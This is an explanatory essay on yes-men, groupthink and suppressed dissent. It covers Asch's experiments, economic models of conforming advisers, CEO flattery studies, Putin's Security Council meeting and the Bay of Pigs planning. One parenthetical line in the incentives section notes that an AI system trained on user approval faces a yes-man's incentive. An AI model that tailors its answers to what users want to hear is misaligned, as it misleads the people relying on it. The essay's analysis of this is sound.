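# Yes-men, groupthink and suppressed dissent: what advisory failures show about candid advice

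## How advice loses its candour: the main ideas

People who decide on behalf of many others, such as presidents, chief executives and the heads of space agencies, cannot check most of what they need to know, so they depend on advisers. The principal is the person or board that receives the advice and makes the decision. Candid advice states what the adviser believes, with the confidence the adviser has, including what the principal will not like. Leaders often don't get such advice, and psychologists, historians and political scientists have spent decades working out why, by studying decisions that ended badly and by running experiments on small groups.

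In an invented example, the director of a furniture company wants to move all the stock into a new warehouse within six weeks, before the Christmas orders arrive. The head of logistics thinks the move will take at least twelve weeks. The IT manager knows that the new stock software has never handled more than a tenth of the normal orders. The finance manager remembers the refunds that followed a similar move at another firm. The other four managers also have doubts. When the director asks the seven of them whether anyone has concerns, each sees six calm faces, assumes the others know something reassuring, and keeps quiet. The director leaves the meeting believing that all seven support a plan they all think is a mistake.

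### Where a warning can stop

The director could use any of those doubts only if somebody saw the problem and said so, anyone between that person and the director passed the warning on, and the director weighed it. A warning can fail at any of these four steps. In the warehouse meeting, the managers saw the trouble but didn't say so. If the story were slightly different, the warning could fail at another step and require a different remedy.

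If nobody at the company has ever moved a warehouse or tested the software, the director will hear nothing useful even if the managers are frank. The company lacks knowledge, so it needs a trial run or an outsider who has done this before. Sometimes people see the warning signs but no longer treat them as warnings because earlier ones did no harm, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls the normalization of deviance. If the managers know and keep quiet, the remedy is to make speaking up easier, for instance by collecting written views before the director reveals a preference.

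Or suppose the warehouse foreman does speak up, in a blunt memo to the head of logistics, who reduces it to "some timetable risk" in the weekly report. The foreman then needs a direct route to the director, or a rule that summaries keep the original wording and degree of alarm; encouragement to be braver wouldn't help. If the memo reaches the director intact, but on the evening after the company has signed the lease, the problem is that nobody weighed the warning before the decision. Earlier warnings might help, as might an obligation to answer serious objections before deciding, but more warnings won't. Weighing advice doesn't require following it, so a director who considers the memo and rejects it for decent reasons has done the job, even if the foreman later turns out to have been right.

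### Yes-men, silent doubters and close groups

Several terms for bad advice have distinct meanings but are used interchangeably. A yes-man is an adviser who reports what they think the principal believes instead of their own judgement. For example, an IT manager is a yes-man if the director asks directly about the software and the manager says it is ready because the director has been praising it all month. Self-censorship is milder. The manager withholds the doubt without being told to, but says nothing false. A direct question will often get the truth from a self-censoring adviser, but only more agreement from a yes-man.

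The warehouse meeting as a whole is a case of pluralistic ignorance, in which many members of a group have private doubts and each wrongly takes the others' silence for agreement. Miller (2023), in *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, traces the idea to the psychologist Floyd Allport and his student Daniel Katz. Katz surveyed American college students around 1930 and found that most white fraternity members had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, yet they believed they were outnumbered and consistently voted to keep minorities out.

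Miller offers two explanations for why people who hide their own doubts take everyone else's composure at face value. First, people overestimate how much their unease shows, so a manager who feels visibly worried sees six composed colleagues and concludes that they are less worried. Second, people explain the same behaviour differently in themselves and in others. In a 1987 experiment by Miller and McFarland, confused participants admitted that fear of embarrassment had stopped them asking the experimenter for help, but assumed that the others hadn't asked because they weren't confused.

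Something similar to the warehouse meeting happened on the board of a small health charity in Denver, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. After the city council refused to legalize needle exchange, one outspoken member proposed running an exchange illegally. The vice president, Mary Seawell, and the seven other members were all uneasy about breaking the law, but they sat through months of planning meetings without saying so. When Seawell finally objected, several others agreed at once. But the objection came late, and the quarrel with the outspoken member started the decline that ended the charity. Management scholars have a related idea, the *Abilene Paradox*, in which organizations act against what their own members want. Jerry Harvey named it after a family outing to Abilene that nobody had wanted to make.

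Groupthink is the psychologist Irving Janis's term for members of a close group seeking agreement at the expense of realistic appraisal. It depends on that closeness, whereas a yes-man needs only a boss. Suppose the seven managers founded the company together, spend their holidays together and regard anyone who doubts the move as an outsider who has never understood the firm. By the time of the meeting, none of them has looked hard at the timetable, because doing so would feel disloyal. Their loyalty now limits what they notice as well as what they say. A secret ballot, which would have rescued the original meeting, might produce seven sincere votes in favour.

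Groupthink and pluralistic ignorance overlap, since Janis listed an illusion of unanimity among the symptoms of groupthink and Miller counts that illusion as pluralistic ignorance. But they seem to arise in different kinds of group. Westphal and Bednar (2005), in *Pluralistic ignorance in corporate boards and firms' strategic persistence*, studied outside directors (board members who do not work for the firm) at more than 200 midsized public companies. When a company was doing badly, these directors tended to underestimate how many colleagues shared their worries about its strategy, and so kept the worries to themselves. Westphal told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that this was most likely where directors had few friendships with one another and differed in background. So closeness, which Janis blamed for groupthink, apparently helped these boards to talk. The psychologist Benoît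 Monin, commenting in the same article, concluded that social ties can either increase or reduce the expression of doubt, and that nobody has yet worked out when each happens.

Analysis is politicized when open or silent pressure bends it towards what policymakers want. For example, a government statistician might forecast that a new benefit will barely reduce child poverty. The minister's aide sends the draft back twice, asking for another look, and the third version uses assumptions more favourable to the benefit, though no one has exactly lied. When the pressure is silent, the aide sends nothing back, because the statistician already knows which assumptions will be welcome. A politicized forecast misleads more people than a yes-man who misleads only the boss, because parliament, journalists and other ministries take it for the office's honest view.

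### Asch's lines

Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s remain the usual starting point for studying how strongly a unanimous group influences someone who has no boss to please and nothing to gain. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes how seven to nine male college students sat in a classroom and compared lines. One card showed a single line and another showed three, one of which matched it, while the other two were off by between three quarters of an inch and an inch and three quarters. The students called out their answers in order of seating. All but one of them were working for the experimenter, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they unanimously gave the same wrong answer. The remaining student, who knew nothing of this, sat next to last and so heard nearly everyone else before answering.

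The task was easy. In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Asch (1956) gave it to 37 students who wrote down their answers independently, and 35 of them made no mistakes. Among the 123 students who faced a unanimous majority, 36.8 per cent of the answers on the rigged rounds were wrong.

The figure of one third is a share of answers, though people often misreport it as "a third of us conform". Of the 123 students, 29 (about a quarter) never went along with the majority, and six went along every time. So about three quarters yielded at least once, but nearly two thirds of all answers were still correct. Asch thought readers should notice the independence as much as the yielding.

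Asch's experiment is useful for understanding advice because the students could see the right line, so it comes close to testing only whether they would say so. When Asch let 14 of them write their answers down while the majority still spoke aloud, errors fell to 12.5 per cent, roughly a third of the usual rate. The sample was small, and the privacy was incomplete because most of the 14 assumed that the experimenter would compare their answers with the majority's. Even so, much of the conformity, though not all, evidently came from having to speak in front of the others. In interviews afterwards, some students who had yielded said that they had quickly decided the group was right and they were wrong. Others had gone along to avoid spoiling the results, or to hide what they took to be a defect in themselves.

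Size mattered less than one might expect. Asch found that a single opponent produced errors 3.6 per cent of the time, two opponents 13.6 per cent and three 31.8 per cent, after which adding more people, up to fifteen, made little difference. Breaking the unanimity mattered enormously. With one truthful partner in the room, students erred only a quarter as often. The partner did not even have to be right: when the lone dissenter chose a line that was further off than the majority's, errors dropped to 9 per cent. In the warehouse, one manager saying "I don't think six weeks is enough" might have freed the other six, even if that manager's reasons were poor. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth draws much the same lesson in an interview with Schlitz, in *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, though Nemeth adds that someone merely assigned to disagree does not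 have the effect of a real dissenter. (Most of Asch's dissenters were acting on instructions, but the students didn't know that.)

When the partner joined the majority after six rounds, the student's errors rose to about the level of someone who had never had an ally. Some of the benefit of having an ally lasted if the partner instead left the room, supposedly for an appointment with the dean.

The basic result has held up. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment at the University of Bern with 210 participants, each placed among five confederates. Participants gave wrong answers 33 per cent of the time on the rigged rounds. Another group, who earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer, still erred 25 per cent of the time. The researchers then asked everyone about Swiss politics, again after the confederates had answered. 72 per cent of participants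 agreed that trade unions should have more power when the confederates said so, compared with 29 per cent when the confederates said the opposite. Across five such questions the average gap was 38 percentage points. Intelligence and self-esteem had no clear relation to yielding, so principals may not solve the problem by hiring cleverer or more self-assured people.

The one-third figure varies by period and country. Bond and Smith, in *Culture and conformity*, pooled 133 experiments of this type from 17 countries and found that conformity had declined in the United States since the 1950s and was higher in collectivist countries.

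Advisers also face harder questions than the length of a line, and the stakes are higher. Franzen and Mader recount an experiment by Baron and colleagues with 90 participants, in which the chance of a cash prize for accuracy roughly halved conformity on an easy task and increased it on a difficult one. If the result of this small study is right, advisers with much at stake and no obvious answer may conform more than Asch's students did. The line experiments do not settle the argument about closeness either. The Bern participants were strangers to the confederates. At one of Asch's three colleges, the majority often included the student's acquaintances and friends, and the error rate there, 33.4 per cent, did not differ significantly from the rates at the other two.

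### Reading the cases afterwards

Laboratories can count how often people yield. Most of what anyone knows about real advisers comes from case histories, which are easy to misread.

A bad outcome does not prove bad advice. If an adviser soundly estimates that an operation has an 80 per cent chance of success, it will still fail one time in five, and people will then ask why the adviser was so optimistic. It is fairer to judge the advice by what the adviser could have known at the time and whether they reported it honestly. Hindsight makes this difficult. Once the software has failed, it looks like the only worry that mattered, although before the move it would have been one of perhaps forty, along with forklifts, insurance and the weather. Good outcomes mislead too. If the move had gone smoothly, the director would have gone on thinking that the meeting had worked.

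Hindsight also makes the labels too easy to apply. Miller concedes that researchers mostly use pluralistic ignorance to explain results they found by chance, and seldom to make predictions. Once a plan has failed, a historian can mistake any silence around it for hidden doubt. To support the diagnosis, the historian needs evidence from the time, such as diaries or private memos, that the silent members doubted the plan.

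The choice of cases causes a different distortion, because someone who reads only about failures will conclude that overruled dissenters are always right. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that a government takes 200 risky decisions. Advisers object to 60 of them and are overruled, and 12 of those 60 go badly. Of the 140 decisions that drew no objection, 28 go badly. The failure rate is 20 per cent in both groups, so heeding the objections would have worked no better than cancelling 60 decisions at random. Inquiries and historians then study the failures, and in 12 of them they find an official whose warning was overruled. The 48 mistaken objections leave hardly any record, because nobody holds an inquiry into an operation that worked and the objector has little wish to bring it up.

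Cases chosen because they ended badly can show where a warning stopped and what stopped it, but not how often dissent is right. To measure that, an organization would have to record every objection when an adviser makes it and later check whether it was right. Organizations seldom keep such records.

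## Why advisers agree with the boss: incentives and flattery

When nobody checks afterwards whether an adviser was right, the obvious way for the boss to judge the advice is to compare it with what the boss already thinks. The economist Canice Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that this is enough to produce yes-men, even if the boss wants the truth and the adviser has no desire to flatter.

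### Guessing the boss's number

Suppose the director of the furniture company wants to know how many showrooms to open next year. Nobody will ever find out the best number, because the company can only try one. The director has a rough impression, m. The finance manager studies the market and arrives at an estimate, s. Each equals the best number plus an independent random error with a variance of 1 (variance is the average squared error, so it measures how noisy an estimate is). Beforehand, neither person had any reason to expect one number over another. The finance manager has also picked up a hint, h, of what the director thinks, perhaps from remarks in the corridor. The hint equals m plus another independent error with a variance of 1.

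The director wants to pay for careful work but can't compare the report with the truth, so the bonus depends on how close the report comes to the director's own impression, m. This looks reasonable because m is a noisy estimate of the truth, so a manager who has studied the market will usually come closer to it than one who made up a number.

But the manager now earns most by predicting m, and the hint is better for that than the evidence. The evidence differs from m by two errors, the manager's and the director's, with a combined variance of 2. The hint differs from m by only one error, with a variance of 1. The best prediction weights each clue in inverse proportion to its variance, so the hint counts twice as much:

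report = s/3 + 2h/3

If s is 10 and h is 4, the manager reports 6, although the manager's own evidence says 10. (Errors this small would rarely leave such a wide gap between s and h, but it makes the arithmetic easy to follow.)

With no adviser, the director's estimate has an error variance of 1. If the manager handed over the true evidence, the director could average it with m and reduce the variance to 1/2. With the yes-man's report, the director can reduce it only to 5/6, so the bonus scheme has destroyed two thirds of the value of the manager's knowledge. The director will probably also feel more certain than the facts justify, because the yes-man's report looks like independent confirmation. Its average squared gap from m is only 2/3, compared with 2 for an honest report.

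A director who understands this might try to work out the manager's evidence from the report. If the report is 6 and m is 5, three times the report minus twice m gives 8, but the manager's evidence was 10. The calculation is wrong because it uses m in place of h, the manager's guess at m, which the director doesn't know. A report of 6 could come from evidence of 10 and an h of 4, or from 6 and 6, or from 2 and 8. Here the manager guessed 4, which was one too low, and working backwards doubles that error.

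### Paying for effort or for honesty

The director could pay a flat salary instead. The manager would then have no reason to report anything but 10, but also no reason to spend weeks studying the market. Pay that rewards effort also encourages conformity, so Prendergast concluded that firms may do best to give up incentive pay to get honest reports. Where they keep it, the boss is likely to keep more of the decisions too, presumably because a report that repeats the boss's view adds little.

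Incentive pay can also send the effort to the wrong place. Suppose the finance manager has a spare week, and could use it to halve the variance either of the market evidence or of the hint. A week on the market lowers the average squared gap between report and m from 0.67 to 0.60. A week spent studying the director lowers it to 0.40, so that is where the week goes. The director would have preferred the opposite, since the first choice cuts the error in the director's final estimate and the second increases it. (An AI system trained on its users' approval has a similar incentive.)

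Firms seem to tolerate some odd pay rules to avoid creating yes-men. *Favoritism in Organizations* (Prendergast and Topel, 1993) considers supervisors who reward their favourites. A firm could monitor the supervisors' decisions directly, but that would create yes-men among the supervisors. The firm may therefore do better with bureaucratic rules for handing out rewards, even if everyone knows they are inefficient.

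Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes men", integrity, and the optimal design of incentive contracts*, replied to Prendergast that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty. In the showroom example, the director could ask the manager for both numbers, the evidence and the hint, and base the bonus on how well the mixture of one third and two thirds predicts m. The manager would then gain nothing by lying about either number, and the director would get the 10. But few directors would ask for the hint, and few managers would write down that they think the director believes the number is 4.

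*Why Yes Men*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, raises an objection that is harder to answer. In Prendergast's model, a boss who reveals an opinion early removes the adviser's reason to work, so the boss should hide it until the last possible moment and discourage advisers from comparing notes. Yet bosses who have yes-men typically make their opinions plain. The post suggests that they may want to display dominance, or that they may have bosses of their own who will think less of a manager whose subordinates disagree with him. The post has no data, but if either explanation is right, advising leaders to keep their views to themselves will help only those who want information more than agreement.

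### Advisers with aims of their own

Prendergast's adviser cares about the bonus, but many advisers care about the decision itself. Brandts and Cooper (2025) give the everyday examples of workers who like software they already know and middle managers who prefer to hire for their own group even when the firm needs people elsewhere. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out in 1982 that advice becomes vague when interests diverge in this way.

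Suppose the head of a road agency knows how much next year's repairs will cost, while the minister considers every figure from 0 to 100 million dollars equally likely. The agency head always wants 10 million more than the roads need, and the minister knows it. If the minister believed exact figures, the agency head would add 10 million. The minister would learn to subtract 10 million, the agency head would start adding 20 million, and eventually the minister could learn nothing from the figures.

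Vaguer messages can still be credible. Suppose the agency head says "modest" when the need is below 30 million and "large" when it is above, and the minister responds with the middle of the range, 15 or 65 million. An agency head whose roads need 25 million would like 35. Exaggerating would bring 65 million, which is further from 35 than 15 is, so the agency head truthfully says "modest".

In this example, the agency head wants 10 million more than the minister does, so at most two different messages can work. If the agency head wanted only 1 million extra, seven could work, and at 25 million or more no message would be useful. Pressing for an exact figure wouldn't help the minister, because the vagueness comes from the gap in interests. The minister's grant misses the true need by 14.5 million on average, so the minister would do better to let the agency head set the budget and accept 10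 million of waste.

Advisers can distort their advice even when their interests are much closer to the principal's than this. Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013), in *Pandering to Persuade*, analysed an adviser who shares the principal's preferences about the available projects but ignores what the principal would gain by choosing none of them. When choosing none is moderately attractive, the adviser slants the recommendation towards projects that will look better to the principal, even when another project would be better for both.

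Stephen Morris's "Political Correctness" (2001) goes further by describing an adviser who has exactly the same goals as the principal and still doesn't tell the truth. Morris's example is a social scientist advising a policymaker on affirmative action. Say the policymaker thinks that one in five advisers is a racist who will call the programme a failure whatever the evidence, and that the other four are honest and find it a failure half the time. A report of failure should then raise the policymaker's estimate of the probability that the adviser is racist from 20 to 33 per cent, while a report of success rules it out.

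So an honest adviser with bad news has a reason to withhold it. The adviser may want the policymaker to keep listening next year, when the question could matter more, and needn't be driven by vanity or money. But if every honest adviser reasons like this, only racists ever say "failure", and "success" carries no information. Morris proved that when the adviser cares enough about future influence, the policymaker learns nothing. Hiring only advisers with the right values therefore doesn't solve the problem unless those advisers can also count on the principal to know that they have them.

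### Flattering chief executives

These are all models, which can show that an incentive exists but not how often people act on it. In January 2001, for *Set up for a Fall* (2011), Park, Westphal and Stern surveyed the chief executives of 1,350 American companies with sales above 100 million dollars, and 572 replied. The main analysis covers the 451 who stayed in the job for at least three more years and for whom the researchers had enough other data. The researchers also surveyed people in a position to flatter these executives, chiefly board members and top managers at their own and other firms, and 3,135 replied.

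One survey question asked how often in the past year the respondent had complimented the chief executive in a way that slightly exaggerated the executive's insight on a strategic issue. The average answer was 3.64 times. Respondents also said they had overstated their agreement on strategy an average of 3.31 times. One manager told the researchers about praising a chief executive for leading his company through a rough patch. Improving industry conditions might have explained the recovery, the manager said, "but I didn't mention that."

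Park and colleagues measured overconfidence by asking the chief executives to rate their own strategic judgement and leadership, and subtracting the ratings that the other managers and directors gave them in the survey. They measured changes of strategy by tracking how each firm's debt, range of products, and spending on items such as advertising, research and equipment shifted over the next two years.

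High-status chief executives, who sat on more boards and belonged to better clubs, received more flattery, especially from people with less status. The more flattery they received, the more they overrated themselves, and those who overrated themselves changed strategy less when the company was doing badly. Performance then tended to stay low. Boyer (2012), in *Warning to CEOs*, reports that heavy flattery combined with prolonged poor results raised the likelihood of dismissal by as much as 64 per cent. Stern, one of the researchers, says in *Flattery's Dark Side* (2012) that overconfidence slows a chief executive's response to poor performance, but does not claim that it causes the poor performance.

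Most surprisingly, heavily flattered chief executives heard as much bad news as other chief executives did. Park and co-authors asked how often a chief executive's colleagues had reported poor results, failures in carrying out the strategy, new competitive threats and unhappy stakeholders. People had seen the problems, said so and got the message to the top, and the flattery apparently did its damage at the fourth step, when the executive weighed what they had said. An executive who has heard all year about his superb judgement can take a bad quarter as proof that the industry is in trouble, or that somebody below has carried out the plan badly. Making it safer to deliver bad news wouldn't fix how he interprets it.

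The correlation between flattery and overconfidence was only 0.24, so flattery accounts for roughly 6 per cent of the differences in overconfidence between executives. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, and conceited people may attract it, although the result held when they allowed for how overconfident 313 of the executives had been a year earlier. How much colleagues flattered a chief executive also had almost no relation to how highly they rated that person in the survey.

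Managers who flatter their chief executive quickly come to resent that person, according to later research by Keeves, Westphal and McDonald described in INSEAD Knowledge. The article suggests this resentment may be why the managers around Al Dunlap, an American chief executive known for intimidating his staff, were so quick to help the people investigating him.

### Loyal advisers and the Russian Security Council

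Dictators often seem to surround themselves with yes-men, even though a dictator who takes bad advice may lose everything, while a chief executive may lose only the job. On 21 February 2022, three days before Russia invaded Ukraine, Vladimir Putin asked his Security Council whether Russia should recognise the independence of Donetsk and Luhansk, two Russian-backed breakaway republics in eastern Ukraine. State television broadcast the meeting (Meduza, *Putin says a ‘decision will be made today’*, 2022), and the Kremlin published a transcript (President of Russia, *Security Council meeting*, 2022).

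Putin told the members that he had not asked for their opinions in advance and wanted to hear them unprepared. But he had opened by saying that everyone understood Ukraine would never carry out the Minsk agreements, the peace deal for the region. In Prendergast's terms, he had revealed the boss's view before asking for his advisers' views. Twelve of the thirteen people who spoke backed recognition. The thirteenth, Dmitry Kozak, who handled the Minsk talks, twice tried to move on to what Russia should do about the region, including whether to annex it. Putin cut him off both times and told him to keep to the negotiations.

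The closest anyone came to dissent was when Nikolai Patrushev, the council's secretary, proposed giving the Americans two or three days to restrain Ukraine, though he predicted that they would refuse. Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, agreed that the West could have a last chance and said that "otherwise" Russia must go ahead. Putin asked what "otherwise" meant. When Naryshkin replied that he would support recognition, Putin asked, "Will support or support? Speak plainly, Mr Naryshkin." Naryshkin then said that he supported making the republics part of Russia, and Putin told him that was not the question. Naryshkin seems to have guessed at the answer his boss wanted and gone too far, though nerves would explain it equally well.

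Galeotti (2022), in *The Personal Politics of Putin's Security Council Meeting*, called the council an echo chamber and thought it clear that Putin had already decided. That inference is fair, because Putin signed the recognition the same evening and his prime minister had told the council that the government had been preparing for the consequences for months. If Putin had already decided, he didn't hold the meeting to get advice. It showed the country twelve senior officials endorsing the policy one after another, which fits the blog post's idea that bosses with yes-men want a display of dominance.

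Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin have a theory of how a ruler ends up with such a council. "Dictators and Their Viziers", their earlier paper, models the choice between loyal and competent subordinates, and the political scientist Scott Gehlbach calls it the first model of that trade-off in autocracies. They extend the model in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (2023), where a dictator relies on a lieutenant to find out whether the regime is vulnerable to a challenger. A strong policy keeps the dictator safe but is expensive, while a weak one costs nothing but brings the dictator down if the regime is vulnerable. The lieutenant can therefore betray the dictator by reporting that all is well.

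An example with invented numbers shows why a competent lieutenant is dangerous to a dictator. Suppose the regime is vulnerable one time in five, a loyal lieutenant earns 1, and a lieutenant caught in a failed betrayal loses 2. A perfectly competent lieutenant who sees danger knows it is real, so betrayal is worthwhile if the challenger offers more than 1. A mediocre lieutenant also notices every real danger, but raises a false alarm in half of the safe cases. When this lieutenant sees danger, it is real only one time in three. Betrayal would probably fail, so the challenger would have to offer more than 7 to make it worth the risk. By hiring the mediocre lieutenant, the dictator gets someone too poorly informed to plot, but also wastes resources reacting to threats that don't exist.

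Repression makes this worse over time. A ruler who has repressed opponents can expect harsher treatment if he falls, so he fears losing power more and chooses even less competent advisers. Egorov and Sonin predict that a dictator may start out with brilliant advisers and end up with loyal but mediocre ones. They acknowledge exceptions, such as Francisco Franco, who brought competent reformers into the Spanish government in the late 1950s. Elected leaders have less to fear from leaving office, but they can also put loyalty first, as critics charged when the US government dismissed senior intelligence officials in 2025.

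This failure differs from the one in Prendergast's model. The finance manager knew that the evidence pointed to 10 but reported 6. The mediocre lieutenant may report every belief faithfully and still mislead the dictator because those beliefs are poor, so more candour would not help. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of the two economists described their earlier work as a "toy model", which gives a rough idea of how things work but is often no use for precise forecasts.

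The theory also isn't evidence of what Putin heard before he invaded. Egorov and Sonin cite press accounts written after the invasion, with headlines about an isolated president and a colossal intelligence failure. The public transcript covers recognition, and nobody in it gives an opinion on a full invasion. Putin's advisers may have expected Ukraine to collapse, or they may have doubted it and either kept quiet or told him in private and failed to persuade him. Naryshkin told the meeting that the US State Department had invented the story of a planned invasion. He either didn't know of the plan or was hiding it from the cameras, and either way his words don't show what he had advised.

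## The Bay of Pigs and the theory of groupthink

On 17 April 1961, about 1,400 Cuban exiles recruited and trained by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs, on Cuba's south coast, to overthrow Fidel Castro. Two days later they were out of ammunition and Castro's forces had defeated them. President John F. Kennedy, who had approved the landing within three months of taking office, asked how he could have been "so stupid, to let them go ahead". The Yale psychologist Irving Janis wondered the same about Kennedy's advisers, and his answer became the theory of groupthink. Because Janis built the theory partly from this case, the case can't also count as a test of it. It does illustrate the theory's claims, though records opened since Janis wrote only partly fit them.

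### How the plan took shape

*Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs* (Bates and Rosenbloom, 1998) traces the plan to January 1960, when the CIA meant to slip fewer than thirty exiles into Cuba to work with the underground. By November Richard Bissell, who ran the agency's covert operations, had concluded that there was no organized underground and that an invasion force would have to do most of the job. Bissell regarded this as an internal change and didn't consult President Eisenhower at the time.

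Under the plan Kennedy's advisers first studied, the exiles would land at dawn near the town of Trinidad, after air strikes had destroyed Castro's air force. Local people and guerrillas would join them, and within about two weeks the United States would recognize a new government. If the landing failed, the men could escape into the nearby Escambray mountains and fight on as guerrillas.

Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, to assess the plan. A committee under General David Gray was rather pessimistic about it, but the chiefs toned this down and reported "a fair chance of ultimate success". Gray later said that they had expected people to read "a fair chance" as "not too good". Kennedy's civilian advisers read it as approval. The chiefs had held back because the operation belonged to the CIA, and under Eisenhower's system they briefed the president on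 such matters but gave opinions only if he asked. Kennedy was dismantling that system, and apparently nobody told him what the chiefs' silence meant under it.

In March Kennedy rejected the Trinidad landing as "too spectacular" and asked for a quieter site with an airstrip. Within days the CIA proposed three sites and recommended the Bay of Pigs. The Joint Chiefs agreed it was the best of the three but still preferred Trinidad. Senior civilians seem to have overlooked this preference.

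The plan now rested on several assumptions that nobody had properly tested, including that Cubans would rise up. Bissell told Kennedy on 29 March that a quarter of the population would actively support the invaders, although CIA analysts had repeatedly reported that Castro was hugely popular. The National Security Archive (2026) has published the CIA's internal inquiry, in which the inspector general, Lyman Kirkpatrick, found no intelligence that significant numbers of Cubans would join in. Kirkpatrick thought CIA officials should at some point have told Kennedy frankly to halt the operation.

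The planners also counted on surprise, even though the *New York Times* had described the exiles' training camp in January. Officers whom the chiefs sent to inspect the camp put the odds against surprising Castro at about 85 to 15, and reported that without surprise the landing would fail. Together, those judgements imply at most a 15 per cent chance of success. In their next report to Kennedy, the chiefs nevertheless expected "initial success", and in April Bissell told Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, that the chances were about two in three.

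Swamps surrounded the Bay of Pigs and the mountains were eighty miles away, so the exiles could no longer become guerrillas if they lost. Bates and Rosenbloom write that nobody pointed this out to Kennedy. But according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, Kennedy asked about it on 29 March, and Bissell replied that a defeated force would have to be withdrawn. Ten days later Kennedy was still saying that the men could "melt into the mountains", and Bissell told Robert Kennedy much the same. General Maxwell Taylor, who led the official inquiry, found that this belief had greatly influenced the decision. Even after the invasion, the CIA's *Senate Foreign Relations Committee Hearing on Cuba* (1961) records Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, testifying on 1 May that the exiles had erred by holding the beachhead instead of heading inland to join the guerrillas. If Bissell did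 give that answer in March, he told Kennedy the truth and it made no lasting impression on him.

### The objectors

Senator William Fulbright, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, learned of the plan from the newspapers. On 30 March he gave Kennedy a long memo in which he called the invasion illegal and immoral. He wrote that Castro's regime was a thorn in the flesh but "not a dagger in the heart". He also warned that the exiles might meet more resistance than they could overcome, and that Kennedy would then have to choose between letting them fail and sending American help, the choice he faced three weeks later.

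Kennedy did not reply to the memo, but he invited Fulbright to repeat the argument at a planning meeting on the evening of 4 April. When Fulbright had finished, Kennedy went round his advisers asking for what sounded like a yes or a no, rather than opening a discussion. According to Bates and Rosenbloom, nobody said no, though several men later claimed to have had serious doubts, and some thought the meeting was staged for Fulbright's benefit.

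The sources disagree about which side Secretary of State Rusk took in the vote, which complicates any diagnosis of the group's psychology. General Gray's notes, in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1961-1963, Volume X, Cuba, 1961-1962*, record that Rusk "expressed opposition to the plan". Gray wrote them up five weeks after the meeting, so he may have misremembered. He also recorded Rusk telling Kennedy two days after the meeting that the plan was as good as anyone could devise. Time's *How the Cuban Invasion Failed* reports that Rusk told Kennedy he was for the plan but privately had no heart for it.

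Gray's notes also describe more argument than the usual account includes. Kennedy said he would prefer to infiltrate the exiles in groups of 200 to 250. Colonel Jack Hawkins, the marine in charge of the military side, objected that Castro's forces would pick off such small groups one at a time.

Arthur Schlesinger, a historian who had just joined the White House as a special assistant, had opposed the invasion since February. In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Schlesinger) to President Kennedy*, he warned that the world would blame the United States however well it disguised its part, and that Kennedy would lose the goodwill he had gained. But he softened the warning by conceding that Kennedy might have to go ahead anyway and suggesting that Castro first be lured into attacking another country. He then stayed silent in the planning meetings because he thought that a professor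 new to government could not outweigh the CIA and the Joint Chiefs and would only gain a reputation as a nuisance.

Kennedy didn't call on Schlesinger at the meeting of 4 April but took him aside afterwards. Schlesinger said that he was against the plan, felt that he had explained himself badly, and was in his office at 6.30 the next morning to put his case in writing. In this second memo he argued that one landing could not topple Castro, that a long civil war would follow, and that pressure would then build to send in the marines. He also wrote that the arguments for going ahead weighed "very heavily" with him, and that the risks of invading "slightly outweigh" those of calling it off. If that was his honest estimate, he was being candid by including his doubts, but a president already inclined to proceed could read the memo as permission. Kennedy replied only that he could still stop the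 operation up to 24 hours before the landing. Schlesinger later called his memos the easy way out, because they looked good on the record and had little chance of changing anything.

On 11 April Robert Kennedy, having heard about these doubts, told Schlesinger that he might be right or wrong, but the president had made up his mind. "Don't push it any further," he said. By then Schlesinger was offering little opposition. The day before, he had sent the president advice on managing the political damage, including a suggestion that subordinates tell any necessary lies.

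Chester Bowles, Rusk's deputy, got less far with his objections. He heard of the plan only in late March, when he stood in for Rusk at a meeting. In *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Bowles)* (1961), he told Rusk that he found the plan "profoundly disturbing". He also said that standing firm could kill it, and asked to see the president if it didn't. Rusk assured him that the operation wouldn't amount to much. Bates and Rosenbloom suggest that Rusk may have feared looking soft in a White House that already found the State Department stuffy.

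The objections stopped at different points. The warning from Gray's committee was lost as it was passed on, and Bowles's memo apparently went no further than Rusk. Kennedy read what Fulbright and Schlesinger wrote but never had anyone discuss it.

Some of those involved thought the advice had been sound and blamed the execution. On 14 April Kennedy told Bissell to keep the first air strike small, and Bissell sent six planes instead of sixteen. On 16 April, on Rusk's advice, Kennedy cancelled the second strike, which left Castro with enough aircraft to sink the supply ships. Hawkins argued in his post-mortem, which the National Security Archive describes, that such political decisions had doomed the operation. But he also concluded that nothing short of open American force could overthrow Castro. If he was right, more planes might have helped the invaders hold the beach for longer without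 overthrowing Castro.

### Janis's model

Janis was reading about the invasion while teaching a Yale seminar on small groups. According to the Yale Alumni Magazine's *A brief history of groupthink*, he wondered how such intelligent people could have fallen for a "stupid, patchwork plan". It struck him that they might have behaved like the ordinary groups he studied, whose members started seeking agreement once they had developed a strong "we" feeling. The journalist William H. Whyte had coined the word "groupthink" in *Fortune* in 1952 to mean conformity that people defend on principle. Janis gave it a more specific meaning in a 1971 article and in books published in 1972 and 1982, and he liked its echo of Orwell's "doublethink".

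Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, present Janis's groupthink model as a causal chain. It starts with a cohesive group, one whose members value belonging to it. Cohesion is necessary but not enough. Groupthink becomes likely when the organization also has structural faults, of which Janis named four: the group is insulated from outsiders, its leader is not impartial, it has no habit of working methodically, and its members share a background and ideology. A stressful situation adds to the risk. The group may face an external threat and see little hope of a better answer than the leader's, or its confidence may be low because of recent failures, a very hard task or a moral dilemma.

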